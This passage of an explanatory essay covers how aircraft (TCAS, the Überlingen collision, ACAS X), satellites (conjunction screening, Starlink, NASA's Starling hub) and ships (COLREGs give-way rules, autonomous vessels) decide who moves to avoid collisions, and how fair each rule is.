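If a unit has received no message, it chooses as it would against an aircraft without TCAS. The two units often still make opposite choices, because the aircraft already set to pass above will tend to climb and the other will tend to descend. The aircraft's positions therefore provide a convention that needs no messages, which is the best defence against the two generals problem. This convention is weakest when both aircraft are flying level at the same height.

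Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment. Every aircraft with a Mode S transponder has its own 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher address reverses its choice. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) explains that, since version 7 of the software, the pilots on that aircraft may see one advisory and then immediately its opposite.

Without a rule like this, two aircraft at the same height could be worse off than the robots on the bridge. Suppose that climbing and descending are equally minor disruptions, and that choosing the same direction causes a collision. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each climbs half the time, so they collide in half of their meetings. The robots were wrecked in only 1 meeting out of 25, because a robot that yields avoids a wreck whatever the other does, whereas an aircraft that climbs is safe only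 if the other doesn't. The address comparison prevents these collisions because it works like a traffic light that always shows the same colours to the same pair.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided even though their computers had agreed which one should climb. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, on courses that crossed at right angles.

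One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic while a colleague rested. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the controller kept moving to a second screen ten feet away to handle a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning and the main telephone line, and the backup line did not work. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the danger on their radar and, according to the German accident investigators' (BFU) *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), tried to phone Zurich eleven times.

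At 21:34:42 UTC, 50 seconds before the collision, both crews heard the traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor in command of the Tupolev called for a descent. At 21:34:56, just as the pilot pushed the nose down, the Tupolev's TCAS unit announced "climb, climb" and the Boeing's announced "descend, descend".

The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that their TCAS advisory was to climb, and the instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. The crew acknowledged and kept descending.

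Both TCAS units strengthened their advice, first to "increase descent" on the Boeing and then to "increase climb" on the Tupolev. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller, busy with the late arrival again, did not hear them. Thirteen seconds later, the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, both still descending. All 71 people on board died.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their TCAS advisory. It also criticised the rules. One document from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, warned pilots not to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory, while another let them use their best judgement. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, whereas the Boeing's operator used clearer FAA guidance on following advisories. The FAA notes that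 both crews were following their own procedures.

Either order of priority would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below. The better reason to put TCAS first is that it gives advice only when ordinary separation has already failed, possibly because of a controller's mistake.

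Later FAA guidance, reported in *Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011), settles the conflict by telling pilots never to manoeuvre opposite to a resolution advisory. The FAA also tells controllers not to contradict an advisory once a crew has reported following it. The rule for controllers would not have helped at Überlingen, because the controller didn't hear the crew's report and the automatic link for sending advisories to the ground was not in use.

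### Why TCAS did not change its advice

Both aircraft had version 7.0 of the TCAS software, which can reverse the instructions to both aircraft if a crew disobeys and the original advice is no longer working. At Überlingen, a reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, as the Tupolev was already doing, but neither unit issued one. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, found that TCAS had worked as specified but that the reversal feature had not achieved its purpose.

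One weakness was that each unit's reversal logic assumed its own pilots were following its advice. The Tupolev's unit could therefore keep basing its calculations on a climb that was not happening.

The address rule was another weakness. Only the aircraft with the lower address could start a reversal, and the other could only reverse to match it. Engineers had already drafted a correction, CP112, that let a unit detect when its own crew was flying the wrong way, but it helped in only half of the relevant cases. If that crew's aircraft had the higher address, its unit could detect the problem but not start a reversal.

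The improved version, CP112E, kept the address rule but also let a unit consider a reversal when the predicted vertical gap became so small that the aircraft were on course to collide. The unit with the lower address can make that calculation no matter which crew is disobeying.

Chabert measured the effect by the *risk ratio*, which is the risk of a near collision with TCAS divided by the risk without it. A near collision here means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These are the results for a standard set of simulated encounters defined by ICAO:

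| | Version 7.0 | With CP112E |
|---|---|---|
| **Both crews obey** | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| **One crew ignores its advice** | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| **The other aircraft has no TCAS** | 9.9% | 9.3% |

On a more realistic model based on French and British radar data, the improvement for a disobedient crew was smaller, from 19.0% to 16.8%.

With TCAS version 7.0, meeting an aircraft whose crew ignored TCAS was more dangerous than meeting one without it. The European model shows the same pattern, with 19.0% for a crew that ignored TCAS and 12.7% for an aircraft without it. The likely reason is that the aircraft following TCAS still has to avoid the direction of the other aircraft's advisory, even though the other crew isn't flying it.

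CP112E became part of version 7.1. Chludzinski, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tested that version in about 8.4 million simulated encounters, timed to be as difficult as possible. When one crew ignored its advice, version 7.1 prevented 648 near collisions that version 7.0 had allowed and produced 40 new ones. When both crews obeyed, it prevented none and produced 23. Most of those 23 involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when TCAS called for the opposite. Because the cases were deliberately difficult, the counts do not measure the odds on a real flight. But they show that version 7.1 trades slightly worse protection when the other crew obeys for much better protection when it disobeys, and no crew knows in advance which the other will do.

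The same update replaced the ambiguous phrase "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". Some pilots who heard the old phrase had increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it.

European analysts identified the reversal problem in early 2000, more than two years before Überlingen, and at least four similar incidents occurred in between. The US committee responsible for the standard disbanded in 2001 and did not meet again until 2004. The technical standard for version 7.1 was ready in June 2008, and the software entered service around 2010. A single worldwide standard lets aircraft from different operators coordinate, but a flaw in it affects many aircraft and takes years to remove.

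### ACAS X

A newer system, ACAS X, replaces most of the hand-written rules for choosing advice with a table that engineers compute in advance. They assign a penalty to each undesirable event, such as a near collision, an alert or a reversal, and model how aircraft are likely to move. Dynamic programming, an optimisation method, then works backwards from the closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty for each combination of heights, climb rates and time remaining. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation in the table. Researchers can check the table's advice against a mathematical proof of safety.

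This makes the trade-off between safety and disruption explicit. If the penalty for a near collision is 1,000 times the penalty for an alert, for example, an alert is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than one in a thousand. The penalties are the same for every aircraft, so the table does not favour any airline's flights.

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) reports that, in simulations, the version for large airliners reduced the probability of a near collision by about 20% compared with TCAS version 7.1. It also produced fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. The FAA estimates that TCAS already prevents more than 90% of near collisions, so the 20% reduction applies to the small risk that remains. The reduction in unnecessary alerts may matter just as much, since pilots who hear them often have less reason to trust a real one.

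ICAO has accepted ACAS X as an alternative to version 7.1 since November 2022 but does not require airlines to switch, so the two systems must coordinate with each other. The address rule remains. With ACAS X, the aircraft with the lower address can start a reversal at any time, while the other can start one only when the first is not restricting it.

### A rule that ignores everyone's interests

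The address tie-break is a crude way to divide a loss. It ignores how many people are on board, how much spare fuel each aircraft has and which one strayed from its course. An aircraft normally keeps its address while it stays on the same national register, so the same one of any two aircraft wins every tie between them. Countries assign addresses from blocks that ICAO has allotted to them, so an aircraft registered in Russia wins ties against every aircraft registered in the United States.

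Hardly anyone seems bothered by this. When ICAO consulted governments and international organisations about the ACAS X rules, which keep the address priority, most comments supported the rules. A government that thought the priority put its airlines at a disadvantage could have objected, although the consultation was not about fairness.

The main reason not to object is that winning gains an aircraft very little. The winner keeps the direction its computer chose to create a gap, which may not be the one its airline would have preferred. It may also have to move, since both aircraft can receive an advisory. According to radar data cited by the FAA, 90% of conflicts needed less than 300 feet of vertical movement. Aircraft using an early version often moved much further, which was one reason for version 7.0. Rosenkrans says a typical response should take at most 300 to 500 feet.

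Suppose that climbing costs one airline $60 and descending costs the other $40. Sharing the cost equally would require a $10 payment, which might cost more than that to process. A collision would probably destroy both aircraft, so neither airline could gain much by threatening not to cooperate. The bargaining solutions that gave very different results for the robots would make almost no practical difference here. Collecting each airline's interests would also take time and give the airlines an opportunity to misreport them.

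TCAS does take physical limits into account. An airline can configure a unit not to advise a climb that the aircraft cannot perform, for instance at high altitude. Ignoring these limits would risk the collision that the protocol exists to prevent.

The division of effort is much less equal when only one aircraft has TCAS. If the other has only a transponder that reports its altitude, the equipped aircraft receives the resolution advisory and makes the whole manoeuvre. The unequipped aircraft's owner gets protection without buying the system or ever giving way. A company whose robots never yielded on the bridge would be exploiting everyone else, but the equipped airline still gains here, because changing height by a few hundred feet is far better than colliding.

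A common standard also stops airlines from competing over whose aircraft moves. Two aircraft from different countries can coordinate without a prior contract between their owners because their units follow the same published logic. An airline cannot install a certified unit that always makes the other aircraft move. In effect, regulators have imposed the conditional commitment that two robot companies would have to negotiate for themselves.

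The rule would be much harder to defend if yielding caused a large loss. In the second version of the bridge case, tipping A's load means a loss of 40 and tipping B's a loss of 10. If the robot with the higher address had to yield, and addresses had nothing to do with the loads, the average loss would be 25 per meeting. Always tipping B's load would lose only 10. If the same two robots met every day, the one with the higher address would also bear every loss.

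Taking turns would fix the second problem. The lower address could win on even dates and the higher on odd ones, with no extra messages. But if the robots' clocks disagreed around midnight, both might hold. A permanent ranking avoids that danger, which is a good reason to prefer it when only 300 feet of altitude is at stake. Synchronizing the clocks may be worth the effort when a valuable load is at stake.

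Expensive losses would also lead companies to compete for low addresses. Airlines gain almost nothing from a low address, but if a high one meant losing cargo, companies would start registering their robots wherever they could get the lowest numbers.

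## Satellites: two operators decide which one moves

A satellite usually loses little by moving out of another's way, just as an airliner loses little by climbing 300 feet. But some satellites now have to move almost every week, and they have no equivalent of TCAS. Operators use email, private agreements or, in one experiment, an automated exchange to decide which of two satellites should move. Many of the satellites are fully agents, because their software plans and flies manoeuvres without waiting for a person.

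### What a conjunction is and what moving costs

A *conjunction* is a predicted close approach of two objects in orbit. According to *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024), the US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron looks for conjunctions every eight hours by comparing the predicted paths of working satellites with its catalogue of satellites and debris. It surrounds each object with a volume that represents the uncertainty about its position. If two volumes meet, the squadron sends the operators a message with both predicted positions and their uncertainties, often a week ahead.

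The operators then calculate the probability of a collision, and most act if it exceeds 1 in 10,000. This probability depends on the predicted distance between the satellites and the uncertainty in their positions, so it changes as new tracking data arrive. Analysts can also disagree about it. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a close approach for which EU analysts put the probability at 1 in 5 and others put it at 1 in 50.

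If neither satellite moves, they will almost certainly miss each other, whereas the fallback outcome on the bridge was a certain wreck. An operator that always moves at a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 makes, on average, 9,999 unnecessary moves for every collision it avoids. Space safety expert Tommaso Sgobba says that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*).

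Each move burns propellant, which shortens the satellite's life, and may interrupt its work. Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, give the example of an imaging satellite that misses a picture a customer has ordered. Staff also spend time on calls and emails. The movement itself is small. *Edge Computing in Low-Earth Orbit* (2023) found that satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, changed altitude by only 1 to 3 km when they faced a high risk of collision.

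If a move costs an operator *c* and a collision would cost it *L*, moving is worthwhile when the probability of a collision exceeds *c*/*L*. If a move costs $100, the owner of a $1 million satellite should move when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, and the owner of a $50 million satellite should move when it exceeds 1 in 500,000. Neither threshold includes the harm a collision does to everyone else. In 2009, a working Iridium satellite and a defunct Russian one collided, leaving about 2,000 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres.

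In 2019, about a week before a predicted close approach, the European Space Agency (ESA) asked whether SpaceX would move a Starlink satellite out of the way of Aeolus, an ESA Earth-observation satellite. SpaceX declined because the risk of collision was only about 1 in 50,000. When the risk rose above 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for acting, ESA wrote again but got no reply. It couldn't tell whether SpaceX had refused or the message had been lost, so it moved Aeolus itself. SpaceX later blamed a bug in its email system.

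### Two satellites that steer themselves

Automation removes the emails but creates the danger that both satellites may make the same manoeuvre. Suppose two satellites in low orbit are due to reach the same point at the same moment. Either can avoid the collision by firing its thrusters hours earlier so that it arrives a second late, when the other is already about 7.5 km past the point, but if both arrive a second late, they still collide.

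TCAS units exchange messages every second, but satellite operators have mostly learned of each other's plans through the screening that runs every eight hours. An operator has to allow 16 hours in case its plan misses one round. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes how Starlink works much faster. Its software recalculates each satellite's path about every ten minutes and typically carries out a manoeuvre within five hours of settling the plan. Two fleets like this could each commit to a manoeuvre before learning of the other's. The paper compares this danger to the 2009 collision, but the comparison is loose because the Russian satellite was dead and could not steer.

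Both operators may also wait. As SpaceNews points out, the cost of moving gives each operator a reason to leave the move to the other. The risk may also fade as tracking improves. But a late dodge takes more propellant because the push has less time to shift the satellite. A push of one centimetre per second along the orbit shifts a satellite by roughly 1.3 km after twelve hours but only about 320 m after three. In *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, Lal (2025) trained a program to identify when an early move saves enough propellant to justify the chance that it will prove unnecessary.

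An operator that can respond late has an advantage, as the robot with the last offer did. If one operator must decide 24 hours ahead and the other only 12, the second can always avoid moving by waiting. Hejduk and colleagues concede that no procedure removes this advantage.

NASA and SpaceX originally dealt with these problems through a fixed agreement. Under it, SpaceX makes every avoidance manoeuvre, while NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them. In effect, NASA gives up some freedom to change course in return. The agreement depends on NASA's satellites being predictable, so it does not suit satellites that change their own plans at short notice.

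### The Starling experiment

NASA's Starling is a group of four small satellites that test autonomous flight. They launched in July 2023 to an altitude of about 575 km (Cannon, 2023, *Starling Swarm Technology Mission Status and Extended Mission*). The original plan was to release them at 550 km, among the Starlink satellites, so NASA and SpaceX designed a *ground hub*, a computer service for sharing both fleets' plans.

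The hub stores the latest predicted path of every participating satellite, including planned manoeuvres. When an operator submits a new path, the hub compares it with all the others and aims to report any conjunctions within a minute. The operator labels each path in one of three ways:

- *Candidate*: the operator is only exploring an option, and nobody else sees the results.
- *Candidate definitive*: the operator will fly this path if it causes no serious conjunction. It can also submit a ranked list, from which the hub accepts the highest-ranked safe path.
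- *Definitive*: the operator intends to fly this path whatever the results.

Serious conjunctions go on a shared board, where each starts with the status "none". An operator that marks one "claimed" promises to submit a safe new path shortly, and the other operator should then hold its course. An operator can also mark it "refused", perhaps because its satellite has no working thrusters or because it considers the risk too low. The other operator then knows that it has to act.

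The hub does not decide who should claim. The designers first considered accepting only paths that caused no serious conjunction, so that newcomers would have to plan around everyone already in the database. This would have penalised operators that updated their paths often, even though it looked fair, because each update might reveal a new conflict that the updating operator would have to fix. If everyone had been forced to update regularly, who moved would have depended on small differences in timing.

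A central hub applying one set of rules could have picked the satellite better suited to moving. But operators would have had to disclose private details of their satellites and obey the hub, and the designers did not think operators in different countries would agree to that. The hub would also have needed to track private deals, such as the one between SpaceX and its rival OneWeb for OneWeb satellites passing through Starlink's orbits.

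The designers instead left enforcement to satellite licensing authorities, which can inspect the hub's record afterwards. An audit could reveal an operator that habitually leaves the status at "none" until the other side gives in. To judge that fairly, the auditor would need to know which satellite moved and the last moment each could have moved.

One of the four satellites, nicknamed "Blinky", needed such frequent reboots that the experiment's planned start slipped from January to May 2024. The plan was to set the alert threshold far below the usual level, so that harmless approaches would trigger the procedure. Staff would watch the automation, with switches to stop it, and would handle any dangerous approach by hand.

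In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite through the screening service, then planned and flew its own manoeuvre. SpaceX normally moves in these cases. The test showed that the whole process could work, from claiming responsibility to firing the thrusters. However, NASA gave no figures for failed claims or missed conjunctions, and because both teams wanted the test to succeed, neither had a reason to hold out for the other to move.

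### Taking responsibility at different times

SpaceX has another arrangement for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits on their way up or down. The transiting satellite is responsible for avoiding a collision while the approach is still far off, and Starlink is responsible closer to the time. SpaceX (2026) calls this "time-domain deconfliction" in a report to the FCC, the US communications regulator.

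Suppose the two operators set the handover at 24 hours. Three days ahead, the transiting satellite's operator sees a collision risk of 1 in 5,000 and plans a manoeuvre. If it works, Starlink does not need to act. If the thruster fails, or the manoeuvre removes only part of the risk, the Starlink satellite can still move in the final day.

The transiting satellite has to hold its course after the handover so that the two satellites don't manoeuvre in the same period and move into each other. Starlink responds to the other satellite's latest path, so it doesn't need a promise or an acknowledgement. This avoids the two generals problem as long as good tracking data arrive in time. The operator more likely to need advance notice also gets the earlier turn.

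However, the backup gives the transiting operator a reason to do nothing. If Starlink always deals with the remaining risk, an operator can save propellant by not moving its satellite when it is its turn. SpaceX admits that it is hard to count how often other satellites move under these agreements. A log of the risk at each handover would show which operators had left it for Starlink to reduce.

### The more cautious operator pays

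Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025 and 207,152 in the following six months, or one every 76 seconds. These totals include dodges around debris, and they don't cleanly measure how dangerous orbit has become, because SpaceX has also grown more cautious. O’Callaghan reports in a 2025 feature for *Aerospace America* that the company lowered the collision risk at which it moves a satellite from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and then to 3 in 10 million.

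Starlink's current threshold is about 330 times stricter than the common one of 1 in 10,000. A collision risk of 1 in 100,000 is therefore high enough for a Starlink satellite to move, but too low for most other operators to act. If the risk would have kept rising, Starlink may remove it before the other operator has to decide. SpaceX reports that, outside time-domain agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months to May 2026. In the same period, Starlink satellites moved to avoid a single Chinese satellite 1,809 times, or about ten times a day, and four satellites belonging to the imaging company Satellogic 5,192 times.

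Nobody required SpaceX to be so careful. Hugh Lewis, a space debris expert at the University of Birmingham, told O'Callaghan that there was "no business case for it". For an operator concerned only about losing a $1 million satellite, moving at a 3 in 10 million chance of collision would make sense only if each move cost 30 cents or less. The number of conjunctions does not explain the threshold either, because the total cost of moving grows along with the total risk.

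A better explanation is that a collision would harm SpaceX far beyond the loss of one satellite. It has more than 10,000 satellites, many in neighbouring orbits, so a large share of the danger from new debris would fall on its own fleet. A university with one satellite has much less at stake, so it can wait for SpaceX to move. This gives the university a mild threat advantage, even if it never threatens anyone.

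Operators could share the burden by agreeing on a common threshold. If the collision risk exceeded 1 in 10,000, for instance, both would have to ensure that one of them moved, and the record would show whose turn it was. An operator that wanted more safety would pay for the extra moves itself. SpaceX could then not charge Satellogic for thousands of moves that Satellogic considered unnecessary, and no operator could avoid its share by declaring that it tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000.

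Payments could also help when the more cautious operator has the more expensive manoeuvre. Suppose a $50 million observatory and a $1 million communications satellite face a 1 in 100,000 risk of collision, so their expected losses are $500 and $10. Moving would cost the observatory $300 and the communications satellite $100. Without a deal, the observatory moves. If the communications satellite moved instead, the operators would save $200 between them, and any payment between $100 and $300 would leave both better off. Arranging a separate payment for each conjunction might cost more than it saved, but operators that meet thousands of times a year could settle one balance at the end of the year.

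None of this works if an operator doesn't share its plans. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a conjunction in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and a satellite whose operator was manoeuvring it without sharing its path. The two were due to pass about 9,000 m apart. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred and cut the expected distance to about 60 m. SpaceX's sensors detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre.

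SpaceX does not name the other operator or give its version of events. Whatever the reason for the manoeuvre, the other operator's silence had the same effect as that of the unreachable negotiator in Schelling's account. Starlink could not ask the operator to move back, so Starlink had to yield. A second self-steering satellite might also have planned a dodge in that hour, and neither would have known which way the other would move. By October 2026, SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026) reported that SpaceX considered unshared trajectory data the main collision hazard in low orbit.

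Moving first does not remove all the risk. Lewis told Pultarova that a dodge leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of collision, and that Starlink could reach a million dodges as early as June 2027. If each of those million dodges left exactly that risk, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. The real figure is probably lower, because SpaceX now acts on risks smaller than one in a million.

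### Rules for who should move

The law doesn't settle who moves. CMS's *Navigating the Orbital Superhighway* (2026) explains that the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has no right-of-way rule, and that the 1972 Liability Convention covers compensation only after damage has occurred. For damage in orbit, the convention also requires fault, which is hard to prove when no rule specifies who should move.

Borowitz and colleagues simulated a year of traffic among 5,824 satellites under five possible rules. They left out conjunctions within large constellations, where a single owner can decide which satellite moves. The table compares each group's share of the satellites with its share of the avoidance manoeuvres.

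| | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of satellites** | 3.2% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 86.3% |
| **Heavier satellite moves** | 0.0% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 88.2% |
| **Lighter satellite moves** | 2.1% | 11.5% | 3.7% | 82.6% |
| **Military moves first** | 0.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 85.5% |
| **Commercial moves first** | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| **US satellite moves** | 2.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 81.9% |

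The researchers suggest that the lighter-satellite and US-satellite rules are arguably the fairest, because each group's share of the manoeuvres roughly matches its share of the satellites. Moving the lighter satellite also used much less propellant than moving the heavier one, mainly because some old, heavy satellites have inefficient thrusters. But every satellite in the simulation could move, whereas many university satellites have no propulsion, so a rule that assigns them 2% of the manoeuvres would in practice leave those manoeuvres to other satellites.

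When two satellites tied, the simulation moved the one with the lower catalogue number. The aircraft tie-break was arbitrary, but this one usually picks the older satellite. The older satellite is likely to have less propellant left, which is a reason to move the newer one instead.

Another proposal is that the satellite with more propellant left should move. If one satellite can make 20 more dodges and the other 200, a dodge uses 5% of the first one's remaining capacity and 0.5% of the second's. But each operator knows its own reserves best and gains by understating them. The rule would also penalise a company for launching satellites with plenty of propellant. SpaceX planned for 350 manoeuvres over the five-year life of each second-generation satellite. Those satellites now average about 46 a year, or 230 over five years, so under this rule SpaceX would often have to move because it had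 left a margin.

Operators can also share an avoidance manoeuvre, although the robots could not share a load. If two satellites need to be 2 km further apart, each can move 1 km in opposite directions. Capus (2023) studied these joint manoeuvres and the proposals operators could exchange to agree on them. Sharing suits operators when saving propellant is the main concern. It suits them less when any movement interrupts service, because both satellites then stop work. Also, if one satellite's thruster fails, the pair gains only half the extra distance.

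SpaceX engineer David Goldstein has suggested that satellites raising their orbits should go around those already in place. This rule is easy to apply because a satellite changing altitude is easy to identify. But it favours whoever arrived first, and SpaceX already occupies much of low orbit. Newman and Hejduk add that operators of large constellations have negotiated their own variations even on this relatively uncontroversial rule. Dickey (2023) proposes adapting some of the rules that ships use, both to decide who moves and to help operators resolve disagreements.

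### Who runs the exchange

Under any of these rules, operators need somewhere to post their paths and claims. SpaceX built the hub for the Starling experiment and planned to keep running it, possibly until the US Department of Commerce could take over. In late August, Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that the department's own system, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), had signed up more than 70 satellite owners and operators but was still a pilot.

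That same week, SpaceX opened its own service, Stargaze, to outside operators. Stargaze tracks passing objects with nearly 30,000 star trackers, the cameras that Starlink satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can send warnings within minutes. The service is free, but users must submit their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres, according to *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (donmcgee, 2026).

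The company involved in the most conjunctions therefore also runs an exchange for resolving them. A rival such as Amazon would have to tell SpaceX where its satellites were about to go, and SpaceX could later charge for access or change the terms. Secrecy is probably a smaller worry than control of the record, because Stargaze can detect many manoeuvres anyway and SpaceX publishes Starlink's predicted paths every hour. If Amazon and SpaceX disagreed about who should have moved, SpaceX would hold the evidence. Newman and Hejduk's design would make the log open to anyone and might place the hub in a neutral country.

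Operators could also use several exchanges. Kayhan Space already offers one, and *Architecture of a Distributed Space Traffic Coordination System* (Kebschull, Stradomski and Lubián-Arenillas) proposes a network of exchanges that work together. The connections between them would have to be fast and reliable. Otherwise, if one operator claimed a conjunction on Stargaze and the other claimed it on Kayhan's system, both satellites might move, which is the danger the hub was meant to remove.

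The largest gap in coordination is between American and Chinese operators. In August 2025, the US government advised satellite operators to coordinate with China by emailing an institute in Beijing. Starlink's software moves its satellites to avoid some Chinese satellites far too often for anyone to discuss each case by email.

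## Ships: who gives way, and who pays afterwards

Satellite operators have no right-of-way rule, but ships have had one for generations. The current version is the 1972 Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). Under it, which ship gives way depends on what both crews can see, regardless of what a detour would cost either of them. Larger losses, such as cargo thrown overboard in a storm, fall under a separate and much older maritime custom in which the owners share the cost afterwards.

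### Give-way and stand-on vessels

In most encounters between two ships, the COLREGs require the *give-way vessel* to change course noticeably to remove the risk of collision, and the *stand-on vessel* to keep its course and speed. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that a steady ship is easy to avoid, whereas two ships that both change course could collide. It adds that the stand-on vessel doesn't have a right of way, because it must also act as a last resort.

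Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, describe how the ships' positions assign these roles:

- *Overtaking*: the ship coming up from behind gives way, and may pass on either side.
- *Head-on*: both ships turn to starboard (right), so neither stands on.
- *Crossing*: the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way by turning to starboard.

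Priority also depends on the type of vessel. Ships that cannot manoeuvre properly rank highest, followed by ships whose work restricts their movement, fishing vessels, sailing vessels and ordinary powered ships. Each gives way to those above it, so a container ship has to go around a trawler that is fishing.

Crews can work out these roles without exchanging a message, which avoids the two generals problem. They may still disagree about borderline cases. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which describes software for monitoring compliance, counts an encounter as head-on if the other ship approaches within 10 degrees of straight ahead. One crew might measure 9 degrees and the other 11, and so classify the encounter differently. That usually does little harm, because a ship should turn to starboard both when meeting another head-on and when giving way at a crossing.

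The roles also tend to even out, unlike those in the aircraft tie-break. Suppose a ferry heads east across a lane of northbound ships every morning and returns in the afternoon. It gives way in the morning, when the traffic is on its starboard side, and the other ships give way in the afternoon, when the traffic is on its port (left) side. The detours are short in any case. A ship that moves 800 m to one side over 4 km and then returns over another 4 km travels about 160 m further, which takes about half a minute at 5 m/s.

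### What the stand-on vessel does if nobody gives way

Rule 17, reproduced in Officer of the Watch's *Colregs Rule 17 Action by Stand On Vessel* (2016), sets out when the stand-on vessel, the ship that has to hold its course, may or must stop doing so. At first it must keep its course and speed. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel isn't taking appropriate action. Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help to avoid one.

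The middle stage is risky because the give-way vessel may finally turn at the same moment as the stand-on vessel. Suppose one ship is heading north and another east, each a mile from the point where their paths cross. The eastbound ship has to give way, so it should turn to starboard, towards the south. If the northbound ship turns to port at the same time, towards the west, their new paths will also cross a mile from each ship. A turn to starboard would take the northbound ship away from the other. Under Rule 17, a powered stand-on vessel must therefore avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side if it can.

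These stages are a compromise between predictability and time to escape. A stand-on vessel that holds its course for longer is easier to avoid, but it has less room to escape if the other crew is asleep. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the 1972 rules would let the stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier than before.

Under Rule 17, a company also could not lawfully program its ships to force others to give way by holding course to the end, because the rule's last stage requires the company's ships to act. But a give-way vessel might exploit that duty by waiting for the other ship to move, much as a transiting satellite can rely on Starlink to move out of the way. Under the US inland version of the rule, printed in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, the give-way vessel must still keep out of the way throughout, so a vessel that waits has broken the rules even if the other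 ship prevents a collision.

The COLREGs leave the timing to judgement. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) notes that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition. Suppose the give-way vessel runs one company's software, which gives way six minutes before a predicted collision. The stand-on vessel runs another company's, which decides eight minutes before the collision that the other ship has failed to act. The stand-on vessel would start manoeuvring two minutes before the give-way vessel was due to act.

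Software needs a definite time limit. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) expresses the give-way duty as a formula that a computer can check. Once an encounter has persisted, the ship must make the required manoeuvre within a time *t* and be off the collision course within 2*t*. If their makers choose different values of *t*, two ships can each satisfy the formula and still surprise each other.

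### Ships that steer themselves

Autonomous ships are good at avoiding collisions when other ships follow the rules. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) tested a rule-following program in 2,000 simulated situations where the ships' shortest routes crossed. Ships running the program never collided with one another, and about 98% reached their destinations. In another 2,000 situations, each with one vessel the program did not control, the collision rate was close to an earlier system's rate of about 3%. These collisions happened when the other vessel ignored the rules.

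Two vessels can share a manoeuvre without discussing it. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters, with no collisions or broken rules. In one head-on encounter, each vessel planned to do half of the avoiding and predicted that the other would do the same. They were side by side within ten seconds. In crossings, the give-way vessel did most of the avoiding. But both vessels used the same planner, so each had an unusually good model of the other.

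The COLREGs' steering rules are written for pairs of ships, so a third ship can create conflicting duties that they don't resolve. Lercher and colleagues describe a ship that is being overtaken by another while a third approaches from its starboard side. The overtaken ship must hold its course for the overtaking ship and turn for the crossing one. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above both duties but don't specify which duty to break. *Navigation-GPT* (2025), a system that uses a language model to advise a ship's operator, handled a three-ship crossing by ranking the other ships by distance and by how soon and how closely they would pass. This ranking gives one ship a sensible plan, but the others may rank the dangers differently.

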